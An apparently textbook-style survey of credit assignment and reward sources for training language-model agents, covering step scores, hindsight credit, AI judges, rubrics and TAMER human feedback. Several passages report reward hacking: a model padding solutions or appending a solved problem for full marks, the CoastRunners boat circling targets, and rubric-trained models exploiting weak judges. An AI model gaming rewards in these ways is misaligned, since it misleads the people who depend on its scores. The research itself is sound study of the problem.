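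The way step scores are combined can encourage a model to write fewer or more steps. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the reward for a step as the logarithm of the probability that it is correct. A step judged 90% likely to be correct gets −0.11 and one judged 10% likely gets −2.30. Since no step can score above 0, a model that maximises the sum has a reason to write fewer steps. Averaging the scores gives it a reason to write more. If correct steps score 1, wrong steps score 0 and one of four steps is wrong, the average is 0.75. Adding 16 trivial correct steps raises it to 0.95 without fixing the error.

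Models do find loopholes in their rewards. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports experiments with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model under several reward schemes. When step scores made up 40% of the reward and an overall verdict 60%, the number of steps rose steadily along with the reward. Under a different scheme, solutions shrank to a single step. In the worst case, the model attempted the assigned problem and then appended a different, already solved one, and the reward model gave the whole response full marks. With two of the judges, training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 updates.

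One fix, a method called PURE, values a solution by its worst remaining step instead of the sum of its step scores. Padding the solution then doesn't raise its score, because the wrong step still determines it. PURE doesn't help if the judge mistakes a wrong step for a right one, and the textbook warns that a model may learn "to sound correct while becoming less reliable".

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome rewards as the hardest to game because they are checked against a known answer. It found that individual steps varied more in length (standard deviation 71.7 tokens) than whole solutions did (50.6 tokens), and argues that this leaves more room for wordy, empty steps. However, the protection depends on having a known answer. In the *ScalePRM* experiments, a learned model that judged only outcomes held up until about update 400 and then suddenly collapsed.

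Agents pose a further difficulty because there may be no way to tell, when a step is taken, whether it is correct. For example, the usefulness of a search query depends on what the search returns. Huo and colleagues judge each action by the environment's response. In ALFWorld, "Nothing happens" counts against an action and "You pick up" counts in its favour, and a run of unproductive actions lowers the credit further. This method takes little compute and needs no extra model, but somebody has to write a list of phrases for each environment, and picking up the wrong object also counts as progress.

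### Replaying from the middle

The most direct way to find out whether a step helped is to have the model continue several times from just before the step and from just after it, then compare how often it succeeds. VinePPO does this for written solutions, using the share of successful continuations from a point as the value of that point. If two of eight continuations succeed from just before a step and six of eight from just after it, the step has raised the estimated chance of success by 0.5.

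With eight continuations on each side, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.22, which is too large to reliably detect a step that raises the chance of success by 0.1. The method also takes a lot of computation, since eight continuations from each of 100 points in a solution add 800 partial attempts to the original one. A fair comparison would give GRPO the same number of extra attempts, as *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Zhang knows of no systematic answer to whether a fixed amount of computation is better used on more attempts with crude credit or fewer with precise credit, but conjectures that precise credit becomes more worthwhile as tasks get longer.

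Even with plain text, it is hard to return a model to exactly the same point, because the intermediate calculations it stores while writing differ slightly from the ones it makes when it reads the same text back in. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) compared credit estimates made by feeding the text back in with estimates made from the stored state. On a 7-billion-parameter model, 33.8% of them disagreed, compared with 15.1% when the stored state was used twice. Only 3.9% changed sign. With software that makes the calculations identical each time, the disagreement disappeared in all 106 cases tested.

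An agent's surroundings are harder to restore to an earlier state. A website may have changed, a message may already have been sent, and restarting a simulated computer can take minutes. Zhang shows that if the surroundings aren't restored, a text log may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent presses button A on some days and B on others, following a hidden condition, and always succeeds. The log fits a world where A always works and B works only on the days the agent chose it, but it fits equally well with a world where B always works and A works only on the days the agent chose it.

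### Judging steps in hindsight

Tan and colleagues avoid replaying anything. Their method, HCAPO, waits until an attempt has succeeded, then inserts the successful outcome into the model's prompt and calculates how probable each of its past actions looks to the model now. An action that looks more probable than the average for that attempt gets extra credit, on the reasoning that it fits the path to success. The credit for step *t* of an attempt with *T* steps is

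hindsight credit = ρ × γ^(T−t) × reward

where ρ (rho) is the action's score relative to that average, limited to between 0.8 and 1.2, and γ is 0.95. HCAPO standardises these credits across the group and adds them to GRPO's usual advantage. In successful attempts, it sets any negative hindsight credit to zero so that no step is worse off.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the success rate rose from 77.6% under GRPO to 91.4% on ALFWorld, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were 14.2 and 11.7 percentage points. The extra calculation took about 8% of training time, because scoring existing text is much faster than writing it. The trained agent also averaged about 5.8 steps on WebShop instead of 7.8.

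These gains are measured against uniform credit. HCAPO scored about the same as GiGPO, an earlier method that finds points where several attempts received the same observation and compares what happened after each attempt's next action. GiGPO scored 90.8% on ALFWorld and 72.8% on WebShop, and its differences from HCAPO were within the variation between training runs.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from hindsight. The score ρ can change a step's credit by at most 20%, but the discount alone cuts the credit of a step 20 turns before the end to 36%. Tan and colleagues found that giving the whole term more weight improved results, but this does not separate the effect of hindsight from that of the discount. The method measures what the model rates as plausible, and Zhang raises the more basic objection that knowing how an attempt ended doesn't distinguish a step that caused the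 success from one that was merely lucky.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tries a different kind of hindsight on longer tasks. An agent searches for documents until its context, the text it can process at once, is nearly full. It then writes a summary to replace the history and cites the turns that supplied important evidence. The citations determine which turns get extra credit.

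If citing turns could earn credit by itself, an agent would have a reason to cite all of them, so the method checks the citations against the other attempts in the group. It treats two search turns as the same if they found mostly the same documents. If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a turn, its credit rises further. If both successful and failed attempts cite a turn, it gets no extra credit. If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite a turn, its penalty may be larger. Turns without citations keep the ordinary GRPO credit.

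The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require several searches through a fixed collection of documents. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 47.0% correctly after training with Self-Credit and 33.3% after GRPO. The 8-billion version scored 40.6% and 27.7%. GRPO didn't use summaries, so part of the gain could come from better use of a limited context. SUPO is a fairer comparison because it uses summaries but gives uniform credit. It reached 36.9% and 32.1%, so the advantage from finer credit is closer to 10 and 8.5 points. The test had only 83 questions, so each is worth 1.2 points.

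Choosing the right turns mattered. With randomly chosen citations, the smaller model scored 32.5%, about the same as with uniform credit and summaries. Removing the larger penalties for repeated failures lowered the score more, to 26.5%, because the agent kept searching without committing to an answer.

### When finer credit does worse

Finer credit did not always help in the same experiments. Yin and colleagues trained a small Gemma model for GAIA, a test that requires web browsing and multi-step reasoning. Before training, the model answered 23.4% of the questions correctly. GRPO raised this to 34.3% and Self-Credit to 39.2%, but GiGPO, which had done so well in the simulated household, lowered it to 13.3%. On BrowseComp-Plus, GiGPO beat GRPO with the larger Qwen model but fell slightly behind it with the smaller one. The smaller model stopped after fewer than seven turns on average and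 never opened a document it needed for the answer.

A comparison between steps uses less evidence than a comparison between whole attempts, because only some attempts pass through the same situation. Attempts that reach the same screen may also have got there through different actions. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore reduces each step's local credit in proportion to how much of the variation in returns is noise. If three quarters of the variation is noise, the step keeps a quarter of its local credit, and the verdict on the whole attempt counts for relatively more.

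*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests mixtures of whole-attempt and step-level credit. Its method, GACA, calculates one advantage for the whole attempt, as GRPO does, and another for each step, as GiGPO does. It gives more weight to the step-level advantage when the model assigned its response a low probability, since this suggests a real choice between alternatives. The step-level advantage gets 75% of the weight for a response of average improbability and 100% for one at least twice as improbable.

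The results on ALFWorld with a 1.5-billion-parameter model were:

| Credit used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole attempt only | 85.94% |
| Step only | 84.60% |
| Best fixed mixture (half each) | 93.05% |
| Adaptive mixture | 96.88% |
| Adaptive weights, shuffled among steps | 88.54% |

Step-level credit alone was no better than a single verdict, but every tested mixture of the two was better than either alone. Shuffling the weights within each attempt removed most of the benefit, so it mattered which steps received which weights. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 98.18% on ALFWorld and 83.59% on WebShop.

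The exact figures are less reliable. The researchers trained each model once, and the reported variation comes only from testing it three times. The 96.88% is from update 275, which they selected because it scored highest in validation. GACA had reached 92.19% at update 150, where Tan and colleagues stopped training.

Reported baselines also differ between papers. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, Tan and colleagues quote 72.8% for GRPO, while Huo and colleagues quote 77.86%. The whole-attempt control in the GACA experiments, which is nearly the same method with longer training, reached 85.94%. This 13-point spread is almost as large as the gain reported for HCAPO at this size. Zhang declined to rank the methods for such reasons. Of 42 papers read in full, only one of the 15 on reasoning and nine of the 27 on agents reported repeated training runs.

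HCAPO, GACA and the method of Huo and colleagues were tested on models of at most 7 billion parameters. All three were tested in ALFWorld and WebShop, but only HCAPO was also tested on answering questions with a search engine, with a limit of four turns. Self-Credit was tested with up to 32 billion parameters and roughly 40 turns, but only on search. None of the four was tested on repairing software, where attempts take from 20 to more than 100 turns, according to Zhang, and a mistake may not show up until much later.

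Measuring progress in finer steps can also hide a failure. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, warns that researchers now use step-level signals both to train and to evaluate agents. If training and evaluation both count opening a relevant document as progress, an agent that opens the document but ignores its contents will score well on both.

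## Machines and learning algorithms as the source of reward

Credit assignment only divides up a reward that something has already issued. In the corridor, a contact switch issues the reward, and for most language-model agents, a checker does. These sources are usually faster and cheaper than a person, but they respond only to what they can detect, and different kinds fail in different ways.

### Rules written by a programmer

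The simplest source of reward is a line of code that turns measurements into a number, such as −1 for a move and +10 for reaching the charger. The code runs almost instantly at every step, so any delay in the reward comes from the task. A million extra rewards cost almost nothing, but the programmer's time is expensive and, outside a simulation, so are the sensors.

A reward rule depends on the few quantities its programmer chose to measure. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. The score rose when the boat hit targets along the course, and the agent learned to loop through three of them instead of finishing the race. Nobody had noticed beforehand that the rule allowed this positive reward cycle.

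Designers often fix a reward rule after training has exposed a flaw in it. In a 2004 experiment, researchers rewarded a Lego robot for staying on a marked path and expected it to follow the path. Instead, it learned to zigzag backwards repeatedly along the first straight stretch. The researchers then changed the rule to reward moving forward.

### Automatic checkers

An automatic checker compares work with a standard. In mathematics, it can compare the final answer with a stored one. For software, it can run unit tests, which are short programs that call the new code with known inputs and check that the outputs are correct. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the rules of logic. The check can't begin until the work is finished, and it may take a fraction of a second or, for a large set of tests, many minutes.

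*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes that this kind of training depends on having a verifiable truth. Someone has to supply the answers or write the tests. A proof checker needs only the statement of the theorem, so it can reward a proof that nobody has found before. But if a person or program translates the theorem into the formal language incorrectly, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

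Answer keys contain errors too. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) recomputed answers in MedCalc-Bench, a set of medical calculation problems, and physicians preferred the new answers. Where the original and recomputed answers differ, a model trained on the original key gets no reward for the answer physicians prefer.

Tests can also leave out part of the requirement. When GenProg, an evolutionary program for fixing bugs, had to remove sorting errors from a list, it cut the list short. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that checking only whether the final answer is right ignores the reasoning behind it. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions earns the full reward a quarter of the time.

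### Critics, discriminators and opponents

A learning algorithm can also supply the signal that another learns from. In *actor-critic* methods, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates values. Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson used this method in 1983 to balance a pole on a simulated cart. The only external signal was a punishment when the attempt failed. The critic learned to predict failure, and changes in its prediction gave the actor a signal at every step, long before the pole fell.

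A critic does not originate reward. Its signal is the temporal-difference error, and if its estimates stay fixed during an episode, the discounted errors add up to

δ₁ + γδ₂ + γ²δ₃ + … = return − V(s₁)

where s₁ is the starting state. The robot that always moves right has a return of 4.58 at γ = 0.9. If the critic values cell 1 at 3, the errors add up to 1.58, whatever it estimates for the cells in between. Those estimates cancel, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping. The critic can therefore move reward to an earlier step, or to the wrong step if its estimates are poor, but the total depends on rewards from elsewhere. If those rewards are always zero, the critic's estimates settle at zero and its signal disappears.

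A *discriminator* does originate reward. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced it as a source of reward in 2016, in a method called generative adversarial imitation learning. The agent gets examples of someone doing the task, but no reward for its own attempts. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the demonstrator's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns more for actions that look like the demonstrator's. In one common version,

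reward = −ln(1 − D)

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state came from the demonstrator.

Suppose the demonstrator always goes right in cell 3, the agent goes left or right there with equal probability, and the discriminator is trained on equally many visits from each. Two thirds of the right moves come from the demonstrator, so for a right move D is 0.67 and the reward is 1.10. All the left moves come from the agent, so the reward for a left move is 0. Once the agent always goes right, D falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0.69, and the reward no longer helps the agent improve.

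The discriminator provides a reward at every step, but it needs demonstrations and continued training alongside the agent. It can also learn irrelevant differences. If the demonstrations come from a brighter room, for example, it can identify the agent by the lighting alone, however well the agent acts. The reward from this formula is never negative, so an agent may collect more by prolonging the episode than by finishing the task. If the reward is ln D instead, every step lowers the total, which encourages the agent to end the episode early.

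In *self-play*, an agent plays against itself or an earlier version of itself. The reward, typically +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of the game, comes from the rules of the game, and the opponent determines how hard it is to earn. The result of a game against an equal opponent carries one bit of information, but an agent that wins 1% of the time gets only about 0.08 bits per game. Because the opponent improves along with the agent, the games stay informative without a human partner. Self-play requires enough computation to play a very large number of games.

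An agent trained in this way learns little about positions that neither side reaches. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed this with KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. They trained an adversary to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, and it beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, although it was a poor player by ordinary standards.

### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that grades another model's output. According to the RLHF Book, developers first used AI judges in place of people to choose between two replies, and later to score replies against written criteria. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the criteria are a list of general principles.

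*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to turn an AI judge's output into a reward. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and RLAIF is the same method with AI feedback. In the standard version, the judge is given instructions, a text and two candidate replies. The researchers treat the probabilities it assigns to the tokens "1" and "2" as its degree of preference. Because the order of the replies influences the judge, they repeat the comparison with the order reversed and average the results. A reward model is trained on these preferences and then scores new replies during reinforcement learning.

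The direct version omits the reward model and takes the reward from the judge. The judge rates a reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. For example, a judge that assigns 60% to a 7 and 40% to an 8 gives a score of 7.4, which becomes about 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. The training program also includes a value network, which acts as a critic and does not supply the reward.

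A model acting as judge can use only what its prompt contains. According to *VARP* (2025), in robotics this is often one image of the final state, which doesn't show whether the robot reached that state smoothly. *VARP* draws the robot's path onto the image.

AI judges have consistent biases. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, cite evidence that they favour longer answers, answers in the first position and models similar to themselves. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls AI feedback "low-noise, high-bias" and human feedback the opposite. Averaging judgments removes noise but not bias. If people each choose the better reply 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority of 21 people will be right about 97% of the time, whereas asking a biased AI judge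 21 times will mostly repeat the same mistake.

A judge may also do well on test cases but badly in training. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), an AI judge ranked descriptions of simulated landings every 20 steps, at a cost of about $5 per training run. The aim was to land on the left, which the programmed reward did not cover. Before training, the judge picked the left landing in 98% of left-versus-right pairs. During training, it agreed with the true objective on only 60–69% of comparisons. Almost all early attempts crashed, and the researchers had not tested whether the judge could rank one crash against another.

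### AI feedback compared with human feedback

In a controlled comparison, Lee and colleagues trained small models on human or AI labels and had people evaluate the results. People preferred the models' summaries to those of a baseline without reinforcement learning 71% of the time with AI feedback and 73% with human feedback. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between AI and human feedback was statistically significant. In a separate test of harmlessness, people rated 88% of replies harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% for the baseline.

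The AI judge was much larger than the models it trained, which could have improved the results. When Lee and colleagues used a judge of the same size for summaries, the win rate over the baseline fell only slightly, to 68%. They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two kinds of label was no better than using human labels alone.

A later experiment was less favourable to AI labels. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label two of the same datasets, Anthropic's conversations (HH-RLHF) and summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). They also tested a mixture in which human labels replaced only the AI labels most likely to be wrong. They found these by training a reward model on the AI labels and looking for pairs where its scores fitted the labels badly. They repeated this over several rounds and used human labels for 6–7%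 of the data. The table shows how often each trained model beat a model without preference training.

| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, with human labels for doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

AI labels were nearly as good as human ones for summaries, but training on them didn't improve conversations. The experiment doesn't directly contradict the earlier one, because Xu and colleagues trained their models directly on the labelled pairs, without reinforcement learning, and had another AI model, rather than people, judge the results. Together, the two studies suggest that AI feedback can match human feedback on some tasks, but not necessarily on others.

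### Grading against a rubric

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for judging answers to a particular question. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave each criterion a weight, from 0.3 for an optional point to 1.0 for an essential one. An AI judge can check each criterion separately, and the reward is then the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

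A rubric for a medical question might have four weighted criteria: the reply should name the likely condition (1.0), recommend a test (0.7), explain a technical term (0.3) and avoid an unsafe dose (0.9). A reply that does everything except recommend the test earns 2.2 / 2.9, or about 0.76. An automatic checker is a rubric with a single criterion that code can verify. In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10, without a fixed formula.

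Gunjal and colleagues tested the second version with a 7-billion-parameter model, 3,500 training questions and GPT-4o mini as the judge. The test was HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They held back 1,000 of its questions for the final evaluation.

| What the judge received in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or model answer | 23.9% |
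| Model answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, made without a model answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, made from a model answer | 35.9% |

Breaking a good answer down into criteria helped, and rubrics written by a model were about as useful as those written by people, provided the model had a good answer to work from. A fixed list of general criteria for all questions did worse than rubrics written for each question. But in the main experiments GPT-4o mini both gave the training rewards and graded HealthBench, so a model that had learned to produce answers GPT-4o mini rates highly would also have scored well on the test. Rubrics also improved on direct ratings in a multiple-choice science test, which doesn't depend on a judge's preferences, but the improvement was smaller.

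Rubrics can also supplement automatic checkers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes rubrics that penalise unsound steps in a mathematical solution even when the final answer is right. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) evaluates AI judges by their accuracy and by how often they give every response in a group the same reward, because GRPO learns nothing from such groups.

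### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* occurs when an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted, like the boat that circled the targets. The agent need not intend to cheat, because training also reinforces behaviour that is rewarded by mistake.

Even an accurate judge can make many such mistakes. Suppose that 10% of a model's replies are good, and that the judge accepts all of these and 10% of the bad ones. The judge is right 91% of the time. But out of 100 replies it accepts 10 good ones and 9 bad ones, so nearly half of the rewarded replies are bad. If the bad ones are easier for the model to produce, training may favour them.

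Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that a substitute for the true reward is almost never completely safe. They called a substitute unhackable if no change of policy could raise its return while lowering the true return. If an agent can use any probabilistic policy, a substitute is unhackable only when the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Each return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If the two sets of weights conflict, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. The proof doesn't show that an agent will find such a change, or that the harm will be large.

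In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much hacking occurs. They trained models on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one. A panel of three leading models graded the same replies against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit were rejected by all three panel models.

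| | Weak judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credit rejected by the panel, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| New credit rejected by the panel, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak judge made ordinary mistakes, such as accepting a reply that met only part of a criterion or was merely on the right topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

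The second problem was the rubric, which a better judge didn't solve. When the panel compared replies using the rubrics, it preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubrics it preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded something for being present, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues don't claim to have proved that this imbalance caused the decline. They trained each model only once, and the panel consisted of AI models.

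Developers can limit the damage by stopping training in time, but the training reward doesn't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the trained model. They had it write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. With the weak judge, this measure stopped improving within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. *Judging the Judges* (2026) instead uses several AI judges during training and makes their disagreement part of the reward signal. Instructions to the judge can also help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the researchers added safeguards to their reference judge after early experiments produced models that wrote to score well.

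### The human bottleneck

The main argument for machine judges is scale. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million pairs of replies to train reward models. At one minute per pair, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 300 years to label them. An AI judge can also grade replies while the model is still training, including kinds of reply that no earlier human label covers. The good results with AI-written rubrics suggest that machines can also take over some of the standard-setting.

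Human judgement still influences the reward when a machine gives it. A programmer decides what a rule measures, and someone decides which theorem to prove or which tests a program must pass. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that Constitutional AI still needs people to choose the principles. The AI judge also interprets those principles using what it learned from its training data, much of which people wrote or rated.

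Experiments support this reply. With Gunjal and colleagues' AI-written rubrics, the HealthBench score was 3.9 points lower when the AI wrote them without a reference answer. When Xu and colleagues ran their method on HH-RLHF without human labels, accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 75.7% in five rounds. With human labels for the doubtful pairs, it reached 87.7%. Liu and colleagues used no human labellers for the largest part of their data, but they selected it partly with a reward model trained on human-checked labels.

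Both sides can be right, because a small amount of human judgement can govern a large amount of machine feedback. This also makes mistakes more serious, since a flawed principle can affect every reply the machine judge grades, whereas a careless label affects only one comparison.

Xia and colleagues use human labels to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose an AI judge prefers model A to model B in 70% of a large set of comparisons. On a smaller, similar set that people have also labelled, the judge prefers A in 68% and people in 55%. The judge's bias is then about 13 points, so the corrected estimate is 57%. Their training method applies this correction to the quantity the model learns to minimise, with an adjustment if the human-labelled replies came from a different model. They warn that simply mixing a few human labels into the AI ones doesn't generally remove the bias. Xu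 and colleagues' results with randomly chosen human labels are consistent with this.

Checking a machine judge also takes human work. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimated how often a DeepSeek model agreed with people's preferences between chatbot replies. The most efficient method tested needed about 1,970 human labels to narrow the estimate to a range of seven percentage points.

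Human judges sometimes disagree too much to provide a single standard for checking an AI judge. For *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a system that writes weather reports, three meteorologists marked the same 100 claims as supported, refuted or neutral. Each pair of meteorologists agreed on only 46–57% of the claims. The AI judge that supplied the training reward agreed with one meteorologist on 37% of the claims and with another on 63%.

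## The human judge's reaction time

An automatic checker attaches its verdict to the exact work it examined, but a person watching an agent live needs time to notice what happened, judge it and press a button, and the agent keeps acting in the meantime. Suppose the robot in the corridor acts every 0.15 seconds. It mistakenly moves left from cell 3, then moves right twice. A trainer who presses "bad" 0.4 seconds after the mistake began does so during the second move right. If the robot applies the punishment to its current move, it learns to avoid a good move.

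*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which deals with robots that work alongside people, identifies correctness and timing as the two key considerations for feedback quality. Timing is at least partly predictable, because nobody reacts in a tenth of a second and an attentive person rarely takes a minute. An agent can therefore estimate which action a signal was about.

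### TAMER

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes a method built on this idea, called TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). The trainer presses one key for approval and another for disapproval, and the agent receives no other reward. The agent uses these signals to learn a reward model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how the trainer would respond to action a in state s. The agent is myopic because it takes the action with the highest prediction.

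At every time step, the agent checks for a signal from the trainer. If there is one, the agent compares it with the model's prediction and corrects the model by a fraction of the difference. Otherwise, the agent leaves the model unchanged, because the trainer may have stopped watching. This is supervised learning, with the trainer's signals as labels for recent actions.

An agent that always takes its top-rated action can still discover new ones. If the trainer keeps punishing a bad action, the action's predicted approval eventually falls below that of another, which the agent then tries. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in both of their tasks, but it fails when the trainer doesn't know that a better action exists.

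To handle the delay, TAMER assumes that each signal is about a single past step and spreads the credit according to how likely each step is to be the target. Let f(x) be the probability density of a delay of x seconds. A step that began *b* seconds before the signal and ended *a* seconds before it gets

credit = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

which is the probability that the trainer was responding to that step. The credits for all steps add up to 1.

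In one of the tasks, Mountain Car, a step lasts about 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assume that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds is equally likely. The density is then 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 within that range and 0 outside it. If the signal arrives just as a step ends, the credits are:

| Step | Time before the signal | Part within 0.2–0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0–0.15 s | none | 0 |
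| Second latest | 0.15–0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30–0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45–0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The agent multiplies the model's prediction for each step by that step's credit, adds the results, and compares the total with the signal. Suppose the model predicts 0.4 for the second most recent step and 0 for the two before it. The total is 0.1, so a signal of +1 gives an error of 0.9. If the step size is 0.2 and the model has a separate adjustable number for each step, the three predictions rise by 0.045, 0.0675 and 0.0675.

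Two of those three steps may have had nothing to do with the praise. Errors from crediting irrelevant steps tend to cancel out over many signals, as they do with uniform credit for language models, unless the same irrelevant action always accompanies the good one.

*Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) proposes a gamma distribution for the density, a curve that rises quickly and then tails off slowly. It resembles the response times that the psychologist William Hockley recorded in 1984 when people searched a display and pressed a button. The paper also describes a kind of feedback that no such curve can handle. A dog owner who sees the dog staring at a cupcake shouts "No!" before the dog has done anything wrong. A TAMER agent would apply that punishment to its past actions, and Knox and colleagues saw no obvious way to divide credit between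 what an agent has done and what it seems about to do.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. Each action was the final placement of a piece, and the agent made less than one placement per second, so the trainers could respond to individual actions and the agent didn't need to divide each response among several actions. After the trainers had done two practice runs, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. An earlier method that learned values took 120 games to reach about 50 lines. Other methods learned nothing in their first hundred games or more but eventually did far better. One peaked at 348,895 lines after 5,000 games, and a genetic algorithm peaked at 586,103 after 3,000.

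Knox and Stone tested the credit formula on Mountain Car, a task in which a simulated car between two steep hills has to rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to reach the top of one of them. Nineteen people each trained three agents for 20 attempts, and Knox and Stone treated each person's first agent as practice. They compared the other agents with Sarsa(λ), a temporal-difference method with eligibility traces, which received −1 for every time step until the car reached the goal. They tuned one version of Sarsa(λ) to do well over three attempts and another over 20.

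On average, the TAMER agents beat the three-attempt version of Sarsa throughout. They beat the 20-attempt version for the first five attempts, after which the two were about equal. Results varied widely between trainers. Agents with the best five trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while agents with the worst five did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version. Some of that gap is probably luck, because Knox and Stone picked the best and worst trainers using results that included the runs they were comparing. Technical knowledge doesn't explain the gap, since the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

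### Does an attentive trainer solve the credit problem?

Knox and Stone write that the credit assignment problem of reinforcement learning "is no longer present with an attentive human trainer", apart from the short window before each signal. Their experiments don't require such a strong claim. Knox and colleagues conjecture a more cautious version. In their checkers example, a trainer can punish a bad move immediately, even if it hasn't lost any pieces yet, because the trainer foresees where it leads.

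The trainer in this example does the long-range credit assignment and gives the agent the result. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) therefore interprets TAMER's signals as estimates of an action's value rather than as ordinary rewards. If the trainer's estimates are good, a myopic agent can follow them. But an attentive beginner at checkers can still praise the losing move, and someone who doesn't know that the door is locked has no reason to praise an agent for picking up the key.

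The claim therefore holds only where the trainer can see at once whether an action was good. Knox and Stone leave for future work the question of how TAMER might have to change for tasks with hidden behaviour or delayed results. A later version, VI-TAMER, looks further ahead. Their Tetris results fit this limit. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent any further, although it performed thousands of times worse than the best programs. The agent's simple linear model may also have held it back, so the comparison doesn't prove that the trainers' limited foresight was the obstacle.

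### Waiting to see the pins fall

Some of the best evidence on this point comes from *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), which replaced TAMER's linear model with a neural network and applied the method to the Atari game Bowling, where the agent sees only the screen image. TAMER adjusts the combined prediction for several recent steps to match the signal, while Deep TAMER moves each step's prediction separately towards the signal, weighted by that step's credit. Deep TAMER also stores the signals and learns from each one repeatedly.

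Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, after 10 minutes of practice, and typically gave around 1,000 signals. The agents' average score passed the trainers' own after seven minutes and a professional game tester's after 15. Six of the nine agents ended up outscoring their trainers. The original TAMER failed to learn a useful policy from the same images, as did two standard deep reinforcement learning methods given the same 15 minutes.

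The trainers tended to wait to judge a throw until they saw how many pins fell, usually 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or the spin that mattered. Warnell and colleagues had allowed for delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds, all equally likely. When eight other trainers used the gamma distribution based on reaction times, the agents learned less well. This is because the gamma distribution gives less than 2% of the credit to actions more than two seconds old, while the wider window gives them just over half.

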